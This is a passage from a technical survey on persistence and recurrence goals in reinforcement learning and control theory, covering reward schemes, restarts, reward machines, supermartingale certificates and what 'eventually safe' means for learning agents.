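SemLTL scores 2.7 to 3.9 times as high as DeepLTL on the persistence tasks, and 1.1 to 1.7 times as high on these recurrence tasks. The larger gap on persistence could mean that DeepLTL is particularly weak at timing the jump, but the experiment does not isolate the jump because the two methods also trained on different tasks. SemLTL's final training stage included persistence tasks with up to two zones to avoid, while DeepLTL trained on its own programme of sequences.

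The rewards also differed. DeepLTL's training gives +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a label the agent should avoid. Ignoring discounting, a jump is then better than never jumping only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of leading to a completed sequence, compared with about 0.2 per cent for SemLTL. DeepLTL's agent may therefore be less likely to commit, which would lower its count of accepting visits even where staying was possible. The spread of its results is also about as large as their average.

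### Judging an infinite run from 5,000 steps

Even for a single method, the count is a poor measure of how often the robot achieved persistence. In the two-zone task, SemLTL's robot completed about 24 rounds in 5,000 steps, or roughly one zone every 100 steps. At that pace, it would need about 600 steps to visit five zones and reach the last one, leaving about 4,400 to stay there. Its average count was 2,503, a little over half of that.

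Very different behaviour could produce this average. Every robot might have jumped about halfway through the episode and stayed in the zone until the end. Or just over half might have stayed for the full 4,400 steps while the others never committed. Or every robot might have jumped early and left the zone after some 2,500 steps, meaning that every jump failed. The count adds up the time a robot spends in the zone after the jump, but the goal depends on whether the robot ever leaves.

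The score can also be too low. A robot that settles in the zone but never jumps satisfies FG a in the environment but scores 0. One that jumps too early, leaves the zone once and then returns permanently scores only for the steps before it left. For a persistence task, it would be more informative to report how many robots jumped, when they jumped, how many left the zone afterwards, and how many were in the zone throughout the last part of the episode.

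None of these figures would establish what happens after the test. Suppose a robot resting in the zone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping out at each step, and always comes back. It will slip out infinitely often with probability 1, so its chance of satisfying FG a is zero. Yet it would stay in the zone for a 5,000-step test about 61 per cent of the time. If the chance of slipping out were 1 in 100,000 at each step, it would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

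Running the tests for five times as long as the training episodes is still a useful check. A robot that drifts slowly towards the edge of a zone might not leave it within 1,000 steps, and training would then not teach it to correct the drift.

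## Average reward over a single unbroken run

In episodic training, the robot and the automaton return to their starting states at the beginning of each episode, so a bad jump spoils only one episode. A system that learns while it controls an industrial process or monitors a site may never be reset. Kazemi and colleagues designed their average-reward method for this *continuing* setting, in which the agent learns from one run that never ends.

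### How one jump can end the learning

The cleaning robot has two states, dock and floor, and *a* holds only at the dock. If the robot is ever on the floor after the automaton jumps to "committed", the automaton enters the sink. From then on, every step earns 0, whatever the robot does. The agent never sees "wait" or "committed" again, so it can't correct its estimates for them.

Jumping at the right moment does not prevent this, because a learning agent keeps trying random actions. Suppose it acts randomly at 10 per cent of steps, the default in Kazemi and colleagues' experiments, and then picks "stay" or "move" with equal probability. After a correct jump at the dock, the robot leaves after 20 steps on average, and the automaton stays in the sink for the rest of the run.

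The sink thus breaks the requirement that the MDP be *communicating*, meaning that every state stays reachable from every other. The dock and floor form a communicating MDP, but their product with the LDBA is not one. Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the goal FG a ∨ FG ¬a. Its automaton has one accepting state for each half of the goal, and no path connects these states, so an agent that commits to one half can never try the other.

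Recurrence avoids the problem because the automaton for GF a has one state, so the product has the same states as the environment. The problem arises for FG a because the "wait" state accepts every word that satisfies FG a, while the "committed" state accepts only words that satisfy G a.

### Restarting the automaton at a price

Kazemi and colleagues let the agent restart the automaton for a negative reward c. A restart returns the automaton to its starting state and leaves the environment unchanged. Apart from restarts, each marked transition earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With restarts allowed, the product is communicating if the environment is, because the agent can travel from anywhere to the environment's starting state, restart the automaton, and go on to any state that it could reach at the beginning.

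They also use *hard resets*. When the automaton enters a state from which it can never take another marked transition, the program automatically restarts it and charges c. For FG a, a failure after the jump leads straight back to "wait".

The charge has to make endless restarting unprofitable. Suppose a policy restarts at a fraction p of its steps and takes marked transitions at a fraction q. Since q is at most 1 − p,

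average reward = pc + q ≤ pc + 1 − p.

If c ≤ −1/p, the average is negative (at most −p), whereas a policy that eventually stops restarting averages at least 0. The earlier bound on c follows when p is a lower bound for all memoryless policies that restart forever.

The last step is to show that the best memoryless policy achieves the goal if any policy can. In a communicating MDP, the agent can always move from a less rewarding routine to a more rewarding one, so an optimal policy earns the same average reward whichever routine it settles into. If that average is positive, marked transitions keep occurring after the last restart, and the automaton accepts the rest of the run. If it is 0, no policy can keep making marked transitions without restarting, so no policy can achieve the goal.

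The proof requires a goal that stays satisfied when any finite beginning is added to the run, because acceptance depends only on what happens after the automaton's last restart. G a fails this requirement. A robot could leave the dock, restart the automaton and then stay at the dock forever, and the automaton for G a would accept even though a was false while the robot was away. Restarts in effect turn a goal φ into F φ, so G a becomes FG a.

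The other assumption, a communicating environment, is strong and excludes the stairwell, for example. Kazemi and colleagues also prove that in a communicating MDP the best probability of achieving such a goal is either 0 or 1. The agent therefore never faces a choice like the earlier one between a 90 per cent chance of persistence and a routine certain to violate it.

This makes a single persistence goal easier than the bound suggests. If the goal is achievable, the agent can eventually stay in states where a always holds and earn an average reward of 1, while a memoryless policy that restarts forever averages less than 1 for any negative c.

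The size of the penalty c matters for combined goals such as FG a ∧ GF b, "eventually stay in the safe area, and keep visiting the charger". Suppose one route stays safe and passes the charger once every 100 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. Another route lets the agent spend 50 steps at a charger inside the safe area, then forces it outside for one step. Restarting and jumping take one step each, so this loop takes 53 steps and averages (50 + c)/53. With c = −1 the average is 0.92, so the agent prefers the loop, which violates the goal. It prefers the safe route only if c is below about −49.5. The bound for this loop alone is −53, which is only slightly stricter than necessary.

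Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to *weakly communicating* environments, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good. A satisfying run must then still satisfy the goal after a finite beginning is removed, as well as after one is added. They call a goal *stable* if every suffix of a satisfying run also satisfies it. Stability in this sense is different from persistence. GF a is stable although it lets a fail infinitely often, and G a is stable too. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, by contrast, uses "stability" to mean "eventually always".

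### Restarts that become ever rarer

The guarantee covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. Kazemi and colleagues show why with FG a in an environment of two states, where a holds in one and the agent can stay or move freely. The agent spends one step with a and restarts, then spends two steps with a and restarts, then three, and so on. (Restarts alone would not violate the goal, because they leave the environment unchanged. For the example to work, the agent also has to visit the other state before each restart.)

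Suppose c is −1,000 and each round takes three extra steps to leave, restart and jump again. The average reward stays negative for about the first 2,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.80, and after 100,000 rounds it is 0.98. In the limit it is 1, the same as for a run that keeps a true forever, even though a fails infinitely often. A larger penalty only delays the rise, because the number of restarts grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

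The learning algorithm will not find this policy because it searches only memoryless policies on the product, and this policy needs an unbounded counter.

### Learning without episodes

Kazemi and colleagues combine the restarts with *Differential Q-learning*, a version of Q-learning for average reward that doesn't discount later rewards. It keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward, so an action's value reflects how much better or worse than average its consequences are. The method converges in a communicating MDP under further conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

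They compared paid restarts with the ζ scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. For each method and model, they sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many of the models, no combination succeeded for the earlier methods. With paid restarts, at least one combination achieved the goal with probability 1 on every model. This confirms that having no way back matters in practice, but one success in 200 is a low bar and doesn't show how easily a designer would find good settings.

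The second experiment allowed the earlier methods to use episodes, while the method with penalized restarts still had to learn from one unbroken run. The researchers tuned every method by hand and confirmed with a model checker that the policies were optimal. These are the training times in seconds for five of the ten models, averaged over five runs.

| Model | States in the product | Paid restarts | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
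|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Penalized restarts were the fastest method on three of the ten models and tied for fastest on a fourth. On the two largest models, they took between 1.5 and 5.3 times as long as the alternatives. A penalty of 1 was enough on eight models, but doublegrid needed 2 and adverse needed 150. The published tables do not separate persistence goals from recurrence goals, so it is unclear from them which kind was harder to learn.

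### What each goal costs a competing reward

A robot usually has other work to do besides meeting its long-run goal. Kazemi and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that must achieve the goal and, subject to that, maximize the average of a separate reward. In their example, the goal is GF a, and the environment has one state with a and one without. Staying in the state without a earns 1 per step, and everything else earns 0.

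If the agent alternates between k rewarded steps and a two-step unrewarded trip to a, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.998 for k = 1,000. If k keeps growing from one cycle to the next, the average reaches 1 and the agent still visits a infinitely often, but this requires unlimited memory. With finite memory, the agent visits a at some positive frequency f and averages at most 1 − f, although f can be arbitrarily small.

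The example covers only recurrence, and the following comparison with persistence is inferred from the definitions rather than taken from the paper. If the goal is FG a instead, the agent must eventually leave the rewarded state for good, so every policy that is certain to succeed averages 0. In general, persistence requires a to hold in every state after some step, so the best average is the highest the agent can get in an end component that contains only a-states. This restriction may not reduce the average at all, if the routine with the highest reward already keeps a true, or it may eliminate the whole reward.

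In a communicating environment, recurrence need not lower the competing average reward in the limit, as long as a holds in some state. The agent can visit that state and return, making these trips ever rarer. The stairwell removes this advantage over persistence, because even rare trips are fatal in the long run. To satisfy recurrence with the highest probability, a robot that earns its reward on the floor must settle at the dock and give up that reward, just as it would for persistence. Persistence still needs less memory, because a memoryless policy can earn the best average available once the agent has settled.

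Kazemi and colleagues teach an agent both objectives with a reward machine that starts tests at random. Normally the agent receives the separate reward. At each step, a test begins with a small probability β, and every step then carries an extra penalty until the agent makes a marked transition. The agent can cancel a test or restart the automaton, but either action incurs a large penalty.

Direct calculation for the two-state example shows that the charge for cancelling a test must be much larger for persistence than for recurrence. Suppose the extra penalty is 2 per step. For recurrence, the agent can earn its reward between tests and make a two-step trip to a whenever a test begins. A charge above about 4.7 stops it from cancelling tests instead when β = 0.05, and above about 4.9 when β = 0.01. For persistence, an agent that ignores the goal and cancels every test earns the full reward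 between tests, while an obedient agent earns nothing. The charge must therefore exceed 22 when β = 0.05 and 102 when β = 0.01. Rarer tests bring the recurrence policy closer to the best possible average, but they also make violating persistence more profitable.

With charges between 50 and 100, the learned policies achieved their goals with probability 1 in all seven test models. Their average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1 on a two-state model called infmem, within 0.004 of the optimum on five of the other models, and 0.1 below the optimum on the remaining one.

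### What the reward machine may observe

Restarts with a penalty work only for some goals and environments, and the designer has to choose the penalty. Whether a reward function can avoid these restrictions depends on what information it receives.

The theorem of Alur and colleagues against rewarding GF a concerns a machine whose only input is the label of the state the agent has just reached. Their proof shows why the machine's finite memory does not help. After enough steps without a, the machine must repeat an internal state and enter a loop of, say, k steps. Suppose that a detour of k′ steps, starting with an a, returns it to the loop. An environment can send the machine round the loop m times between detours. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward exceeds that of the loop alone by at most k′/(mk + k′). For k = 3, k′ = 5 and m = 100, that is less than 0.02.

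Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for particular states, actions and labels could do better. Le and colleagues prove that no Markov reward for a recurrence goal, which can depend on the whole transition (s, u, s′) but has no memory, can work for all transition probabilities, even if the designer knows everything else about the environment.

A similar argument works for persistence. Suppose one action leads with probability 0.5 to a state where *a* holds forever, and otherwise to a dead end. A second action leads to a state where *a* holds and the robot stays, except that at each step it slips with probability s to a state where *a* is false and then returns. If s is 0, the second action is certain to succeed, so its average reward must be higher than the first action's. If s is positive, it is certain to fail, so its average reward must be lower. But as s shrinks towards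 0, the second action's average reward approaches its value at s = 0, so for small enough s it is still higher than the first action's, and no fixed Markov reward gets both cases right.

Le and colleagues' machine handles both cases correctly because it records past transitions. Until the first slip, the a-state appears safe to stay in, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step there. Once it records a slip, it permanently stops giving those rewards. The average is therefore 1 if s is 0 and 0 if s is 0.001. The result depends only on whether a transition ever happens, not on how often.

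| Reward | What it observes at each step | What it stores | What the designer knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only machine (Alur and colleagues) | label of the new state | one of finitely many internal states | the goal | fails for GF a |
| Markov reward | state, action and next state | nothing | goal, states, actions and labels | fails for both goals |
| Full reward machine (Le and colleagues) | state, action and next state | automaton state, a flag for deviations, and all transitions so far | goal, states, actions and labels | works for every ω-regular goal |

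The negative and positive theorems are compatible because Le and colleagues' machine takes more than labels as input, and the designer builds a new machine for each set of states, actions and labels.

The guarantee of Le and colleagues also covers policies with unlimited memory. Every policy's average reward is at most its probability of achieving the goal, so a policy can no longer get a high average by failing ever more rarely. The two-state environment has only four transitions. Once all four have been recorded, the next departure from the a-state ends the reward permanently, and the policy averages 0. A policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also has a probability of success within ε of the best.

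The drawback is the machine's exponential size. An environment with ten states and four actions has 400 possible transitions, which allows more than 10¹²⁰ different records. Because the record only grows, the product is generally not communicating, so the convergence guarantee for Differential Q-learning does not apply. Le and colleagues learn from a simulator that they can reset, and their method reaches an optimal policy only in the limit. Their translation needs no charge and tolerates irreversible mistakes in the environment, but it does not let the agent learn from a single unbroken run.

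## Controllers that reach a safe region and stay there

Control engineers needed machines to settle long before anyone trained them with rewards, and they call this property *stability*. They usually prove it for one fixed controller. The machine and its surroundings then form a single system with no choices left to make, and the proof needs neither a reward nor an automaton. However, not every meaning of "stability" amounts to FG a ("eventually always a").

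### Reaching, staying and converging

Suppose a cart on a straight track is x metres from a marker, with x negative to the left, and a holds when the cart is within 1 metre of the marker. A controller is a rule for the cart's next position. (The cart is an invented example, and its figures come from direct calculation.) Four properties are easy to confuse with persistence:

- The cart *reaches* the region if a holds at least once, which is F a.
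- The region is *closed* if the cart never leaves it after entering.
- The cart *converges* to the marker if, for every distance ε > 0, it eventually stays within ε of the marker.
- The marker is *Lyapunov stable*, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a cart starting within δ of the marker stays within ε of it at every step.

In the table, "yes" means that the property holds from every starting position.

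| Rule for the next position | Reaches the region | Region closed | FG a | Converges to the marker | Marker Lyapunov stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve x | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reverse the sign of x | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Halve x, then add 0.25 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Double x inside the region, go to 0 from outside | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Go to 2 from inside the region, to 0 from outside | yes | no | no | no | no |

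Under the doubling rule, a cart at 0.3 moves to 0.6, then 1.2, then 0, where it stays. Every run converges and satisfies FG a, but a cart that starts even one millionth of a metre from the marker leaves the region before settling. Under sign reversal, by contrast, a cart near the marker stays near it, while a cart at 3 alternates between 3 and −3 forever. Halving and adding 0.25 takes the cart to 0.5, which is the wrong point but still inside the region, so FG a holds. The remaining rule achieves only recurrence.

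Convergence to the marker implies FG a because the region extends one metre around it. Getting closer and closer to the region is not enough. For example, a rule that halves the cart's distance to the region at each step moves the cart from position 3 to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, so it never enters the region.

### Convergence and closure

The standard proof of persistence shows *convergence*, meaning that every run reaches some set C of states, and *closure*, meaning that no step leads out of C. If a holds throughout C, then FG a follows.

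Edsger Dijkstra introduced the idea to computing in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). He wanted a ring of machines to recover from any starting state, although each machine sees only its neighbours. In one of his solutions, with three machines, each machine holds a number from 0 to 2. The first machine may move when its number equals the last machine's. It moves by adding 1 to its number, or by returning to 0 if the number is 2. Each of the other machines may move when its number differs from its predecessor's, and it moves by copying its predecessor's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move.

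When the numbers are 0, 1, 2, the second and third machines may both move. If the second moves, the numbers become 0, 0, 2, and only the third may move. The ring continues with 0, 0, 0, then 1, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 0, and the right to move circulates forever. Closure holds because a move from a legitimate state passes the right to move to the next machine. Convergence is harder to prove because a move, though it never increases the number of machines that may move, need not reduce it. The ring satisfies both a persistence goal, that eventually exactly one machine may move at any time, and a recurrence goal, that every machine gets its turn infinitely often. A fault that scrambles the numbers just puts the ring in a new starting state, so the ring recovers from any finite number of faults.

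Podelski and Wagner (2006), in *Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, studied the same kind of requirement for systems that combine continuous motion with switches, such as a room whose heater is controlled by a thermostat. Their *region stability* requires FG a on every run, so a run may enter and leave the region before it stays there. The doubling rule satisfies this requirement although its region is not closed, and the proof uses a smaller C that contains only the marker.

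Without randomness, if every run satisfies FG a, the set of all states from which a never fails is a suitable C. No step leaves this set, and every run eventually enters it. It is hard to find such a set, or to prove that every run reaches it, without following infinitely many runs.

### A function that runs down

A designer can prove convergence with a function V that assigns a number to each state. Suppose the cart starts at 7.2, moves half a metre towards the marker at every step outside the region, and stays put inside it. Let V be the cart's distance from the marker. V is never negative and falls by 0.5 at each step outside the region, so the cart can take at most 14 such steps (7.2/0.5 = 14.4); it actually takes 13. Since the region is closed, the settling time is also at most 14. Control engineers call such functions *Lyapunov functions*, and computer scientists use the closely related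 *ranking functions* to prove that programs stop.

If the region is not closed, persistence also requires that V never rise inside the region. Each failure then lowers V and no step raises it, so the number of failures is at most the starting value of V divided by the amount V falls at each failure. For the doubling rule, let V be 0 at the marker and 1 everywhere else. V falls by 1 at a step outside the region and never rises, so a fails at most once. But this does not bound the settling time. Starting from 0.001, the failure comes at step 10, and starting from 0.000001, it comes at step 20.

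A certificate for recurrence can let V rise again after each visit to a. If a marks the cleaning robot's dock, V can be the number of steps left until the robot's next return. V falls by 1 at every step while the robot is away, then jumps to the length of the new trip when the robot sets out again. The trips can grow without limit, lasting 10 steps, then 20, then 40, because the proof only has to show that each trip ends.

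| Goal | V where a fails | V where a holds |
|---|---|---|
| GF a | falls by at least a fixed amount | may rise to any finite value |
| FG a | falls by at least a fixed amount | must not rise |

Both goals have certificates of the same form, but the one for persistence is stricter. Only the recurrence certificate lets V reset at every visit, so under persistence the initial value of V has to suffice for the whole run.

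### When V falls only on average

In a random system, V may rise by chance, so the conditions must apply to its expected value. A *supermartingale* is a sequence of random values whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above the current one. A gambler's money in a game with unfavourable odds is an example. A *ranking supermartingale* is also non-negative and falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step on average until the run reaches its target. This guarantees that the run reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V/ε steps on average, where V is the starting value.

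Suppose the cart now moves in whole metres. At each step it goes 1 metre towards the marker with probability 0.75 and 1 metre away with probability 0.25. Its distance from the marker falls by 0.5 on average, so a cart starting at 7 reaches the region after at most 14 steps on average. (The exact figure is 12.)

Whether the cart stays in the region depends on what happens inside. At 1 metre, it still has a 25 per cent chance of stepping back out. If a brake holds the cart once it gets to the marker, the distance does not rise on average anywhere in the region, and a is expected to fail at most 14 times over the whole run. With probability 1, a therefore fails only finitely often. *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties* (Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) gives a rule of this kind. According to a later paper, the rule requires a quantity, such as the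 distance here, to fall strictly on average outside the region and not to rise on average inside it.

Now suppose the brake slips, so that a cart at the marker rolls 1 metre away with probability 0.1 at each step. The cart's behaviour outside the region is unchanged, so the distance is still a valid ranking supermartingale for reaching the region. But the cart always returns to the marker and can slip again, so it leaves infinitely often with probability 1. The distance therefore proves only recurrence here, although it proved persistence when the brake held.

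Requiring a fixed average fall excludes some systems that settle. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 on a coin forever, borrowing when necessary. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but the chance of winning is (1 − ε)/2 while the gambler is in debt. The goal is "eventually always in debt".

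A gambler who owes d dollars becomes solvent again with probability ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᵈ, which for ε = 0.1 is about 0.82 for a debt of $1 and 0.13 for a debt of $10. After each recovery, the fair coin eventually leads back to a debt of $1, so the chance of becoming solvent N more times is about 0.82ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The goal therefore has probability 1, although no set of debts is closed. A ranking supermartingale cannot prove even that the solvent gambler falls into debt. It must decrease by a fixed average amount at each step, which would make the expected time to reach debt finite, but that time is infinite.

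Abate and Ichtchenko turn this argument into a general method. For persistence, the designer looks for a set J of good states that the run reaches with probability 1 from every state it may pass through. From any state in J, the chance of another failure must also be at most some fixed number below 1. If FG a has probability 1, such a J always exists. One choice is the set of all good states from which the chance of another failure is at most one half. If FG a has a lower probability, the designer also chooses a larger region I and shows that FG a is at least as likely as never leaving I. With a suitable I, this lower bound is as close to the true probability as desired.

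For systems with countably many states, they also express every part of the proof through supermartingales. They present the result as the first certificates of this kind that use ordinary numerical functions and exist for every ω-regular goal that holds with probability 1. Their existence does not make the certificates easy to find, because the proof defines J using the failure probabilities that the designer is trying to bound.

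Other recent work gives up this completeness to make the search practical. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers systems and controllers described by polynomials, and acknowledges that some goals have no certificate of its type even when they are satisfied. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the rule that V can never be negative. In its experiments, this change let an automated search that fits V to a fixed template succeed substantially more often.

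### A learned controller with a learned certificate

Neural networks can represent V as well as the controller. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) trained neural ranking supermartingales for random systems, but assumed that the system cannot leave the region once inside, which reduces FG a to F a. In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) aimed to remove this assumption. A pendulum, for example, can fall after reaching the upright position unless the controller prevents it.

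The controller and V were separate neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the region and 0 elsewhere, provided only a reasonable starting policy. Then a learner and a verifier took turns. The learner adjusted both networks to satisfy the conditions on V at a set of sample states. The verifier divided the state space into a fine grid and checked the average fall in V at each grid point, with a safety margin large enough to cover all the states in between. Points that failed became new training data for the learner. If time ran out, the method returned "unknown".

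It succeeded on both test systems. A two-dimensional linear system took 5 rounds and 3,660 seconds, and a pendulum with random disturbances took 4 rounds and 2,619 seconds. The target regions were undemanding, however. They covered about 97 and 98 per cent of the state space, leaving out only two small rectangles in each case. For the pendulum, the region included angles of almost 3 radians from upright, so remaining in it does not mean balancing. (The learned V does single out a smaller area within the region.)

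There is a more serious problem with the theorem behind the method. It sets three conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V falls on average by at least ε wherever V ≥ M.
3. Outside the region, V ≥ M + LΔ + δ.

Here M, ε and δ are positive numbers, Δ is the longest possible step and L limits how fast V changes with position. The states with V ≤ M form a core, and the third condition puts the core so deep inside the region that one step from it cannot lead outside. The first two conditions guarantee that the system always returns to the core. On any one trip away from the core, the chance of leaving the region before returning is at most

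p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ).

The argument is sound up to this point, but Ansaripour and colleagues then treat p as the chance of ever leaving the region after entering the core, and conclude that the system leaves N times with probability at most pᴺ. This does not follow, because the conditions don't limit how V changes inside the core. The system can make repeated trips out of the core, each with a new chance of leaving the region.

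The cart with the slipping brake is a counterexample. Let the region be every position within 2 metres of the marker, let V be the distance from the marker, and take M = 1, ε = 0.5 and L = Δ = δ = 1. All three conditions hold, and p is 2/3. Yet each time the cart is at the marker, it has a chance of 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1 in 160, of rolling straight out to 3 metres. It always returns to the marker, so with probability 1 it leaves the region infinitely often. The conditions do guarantee recurrence, meaning that the system visits the core again and again.

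Ansaripour and colleagues left out the condition that V must not rise on average inside the region, for a practical reason. Their verifier requires a margin at every grid point, so it can confirm only that V strictly decreases on average. A continuous V on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, and V cannot decrease from that point.

A separate closure check could repair the proof. The random disturbances in both experiments have a maximum size, so a verifier could search for a set inside the region that even the worst disturbance cannot push the system out of. The learned controllers may well have such a set, but the published conditions do not establish it. If the disturbances have no maximum size, as with normally distributed noise added at every step, usually no proof can work, because the chance of leaving a bounded region never drops below some positive level and FG a has probability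 0 under any controller.

The grid also limits the size of the system. Each side of the state space in these tests is about 2,000 grid cells long, which makes about 4 million cells in two dimensions. At the same resolution, 17 dimensions would need more than 10⁵⁶ cells. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a 17-dimensional model of an F16 fighter jet. The jet had to settle in a target region without ever violating its safety limits. Their method treats this as minimising a cost under constraints. An inner problem optimises the policy, and an outer problem optimises one extra variable that acts as a limit on the cost. They tested the controllers on benchmark tasks, which gives weaker evidence than a sound proof but is possible for systems this large, where a grid is impractical.

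### Steady reward as a persistence goal

Stability can also mean that performance does not fluctuate. In *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) measure this in three ways for average reward. *Global variance* measures how much the average reward differs from one run to another. *Local variance* measures how far the rewards within a run stray from that run's average, and *hybrid variance* measures how far they stray from the average over all runs.

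Suppose the reward is the amount of video data that arrives each second, in megabits. These three streams all average 2:

| Stream | Global variance | Local variance | Hybrid variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 every second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 every third second, otherwise 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| A fair coin chooses between 1 every second and 3 every second | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As long as the long-run averages exist, hybrid variance is the sum of the other two.

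Asking for zero hybrid variance amounts to setting a persistence goal. For each possible reward β, the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues checks whether some policy can satisfy the co-Büchi goal "eventually always a reward of β" with probability 1. The whole calculation takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of states times the number of actions. A policy can achieve zero hybrid variance without settling on one reward, as when a stream delivers 2 megabits except at seconds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But if any policy achieves zero hybrid variance, some policy does so by settling.

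The other two measures are less closely related to persistence. For zero local variance, each run may settle at its own level, just as the robot could settle in either of two regions. The algorithm finds the states from which a single level is achievable and steers the system to one of them. A run can have zero global variance without ever settling, like the stream with 6 megabits every third second.

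Small variance does not approximate persistence either. If each a earns a reward of 1, option B from the earlier comparison has a local variance of only 0.0099 but is certain to violate FG a.

### What a certificate adds to a reward

A reward ranks policies but guarantees nothing about the one an agent learns. A certificate can provide a guarantee for a single policy, though it does not show whether a better policy exists. It reduces a claim about infinite runs, which no finite test can prove, to inequalities about single steps that a computer can check state by state.

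A certificate can also help a designer choose ζ in the charge scheme for persistence, because it limits the number of early failures. The cart with the good brake has at most 14 early failures on average, so its expected charge is at most 14(1 − ζ), or 0.014 when ζ = 0.999. A policy that minimises the expected charge can do no worse. The probability of violating FG a is never more than the expected charge, so an agent that finds such a policy violates persistence with a probability of at most 1.4 per cent.

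These results depend on an accurate model. Unlike a learning agent, Ansaripour and colleagues' verifier needs the equations of motion, the distribution of the disturbances and a limit on how sharply the motion can change. If the cart really moves towards the marker with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, V falls by only 0.2 per step on average, and the bound rises from 14 steps to 35. At a probability of 0.5, there is no bound. A much smaller error in the model of the brake has a larger effect. If the brake slips once in 10,000 steps instead of never, the probability of persistence drops from 1 to 0.

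The choice of time step is an assumption too. *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026) shows that the Euler–Maruyama method, a common way of approximating continuous random motion with short steps, can destroy the certainty of reaching a target. The same kind of error can occur without randomness. Suppose a cart moves continuously towards the marker at a speed of x³ metres per second. From 10 metres away, it enters the region in about half a second, but a model with steps of 0.1 seconds puts it at −90 metres after one step and at 72,810 after two. Errors can also hide failures, since a cart that swings out of the region and back between measurements satisfies FG a in a model that records only the measured positions.

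## Safety after convergence in learning agents

A certificate covers one fixed controller, but a learning agent keeps changing its controller. The claim that such an agent "eventually becomes safe" can therefore refer either to an agent whose policy is frozen after training or to one that keeps learning. In both cases the claim is that the agent does nothing unsafe from some step on, which has the form FG safe, but the run starts at deployment in the first case and at the beginning of training in the second.

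Neither claim limits what happens before convergence. FG safe holds for an agent that causes a thousand disasters before becoming permanently safe, just as it does for an agent that has a single near miss.

### One log under three requirements

Suppose an agent handles a company's email and must never send a message outside the company. In the first 1,000 steps of its log, steps 12, 13 and 640 are unsafe. Step 12 already violates G safe. Whether the run satisfies FG safe or GF safe depends on what the agent does after step 1,000.

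| After step 1,000 | G safe | FG safe | GF safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step is unsafe | no | yes | yes |
| One step in every 1,000 is unsafe | no | no | yes |
| All but one step in every 1,000 are unsafe | no | no | yes |
| Every step is unsafe | no | no | no |

GF safe requires only that the agent keeps returning to safety, so an agent that is unsafe 99.9 per cent of the time can satisfy it. That agent would fail FG safe, but FG safe doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. If the message at step 640 contained the whole customer database, the first row would still satisfy FG safe.

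### When the two claims come apart

If training stops after a fixed number of steps, only finitely many of those steps can be unsafe. The claim "the agent eventually stops failing in training" is then true of every agent, so it is informative only for an agent that never stops learning.

Exploration can prevent a learning agent from satisfying FG safe. Q-learning's standard convergence guarantee requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If one of those actions is unsafe, an agent that meets this requirement takes infinitely many unsafe steps, so the learning run violates FG safe even if its estimates converge to those of a perfectly safe policy.

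An agent that explores less and less often may still never stop taking unsafe actions. Suppose it tries an unsafe action in episode k with probability 1/k, independently of earlier episodes. It then tries the action about 14 times on average in the first million episodes, and infinitely often with probability 1. If the probability is 1/k² instead, the agent tries the action only about 1.6 times in total on average, so the failures eventually stop. But finitely many tries don't guarantee that the agent learns the action's true value.

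An agent can also stop failing in training and still be unsafe after deployment. If nobody in training ever asks the email agent to write to an outside lawyer, its lack of failures there is no evidence of how it would respond to that request.

### What constrained learning guarantees

Researchers often model safety in reinforcement learning as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a threshold τ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal as maximising reward while satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. Many algorithms violate the constraints during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) describes these violations as significant, particularly when an agent explores new states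 or actions.

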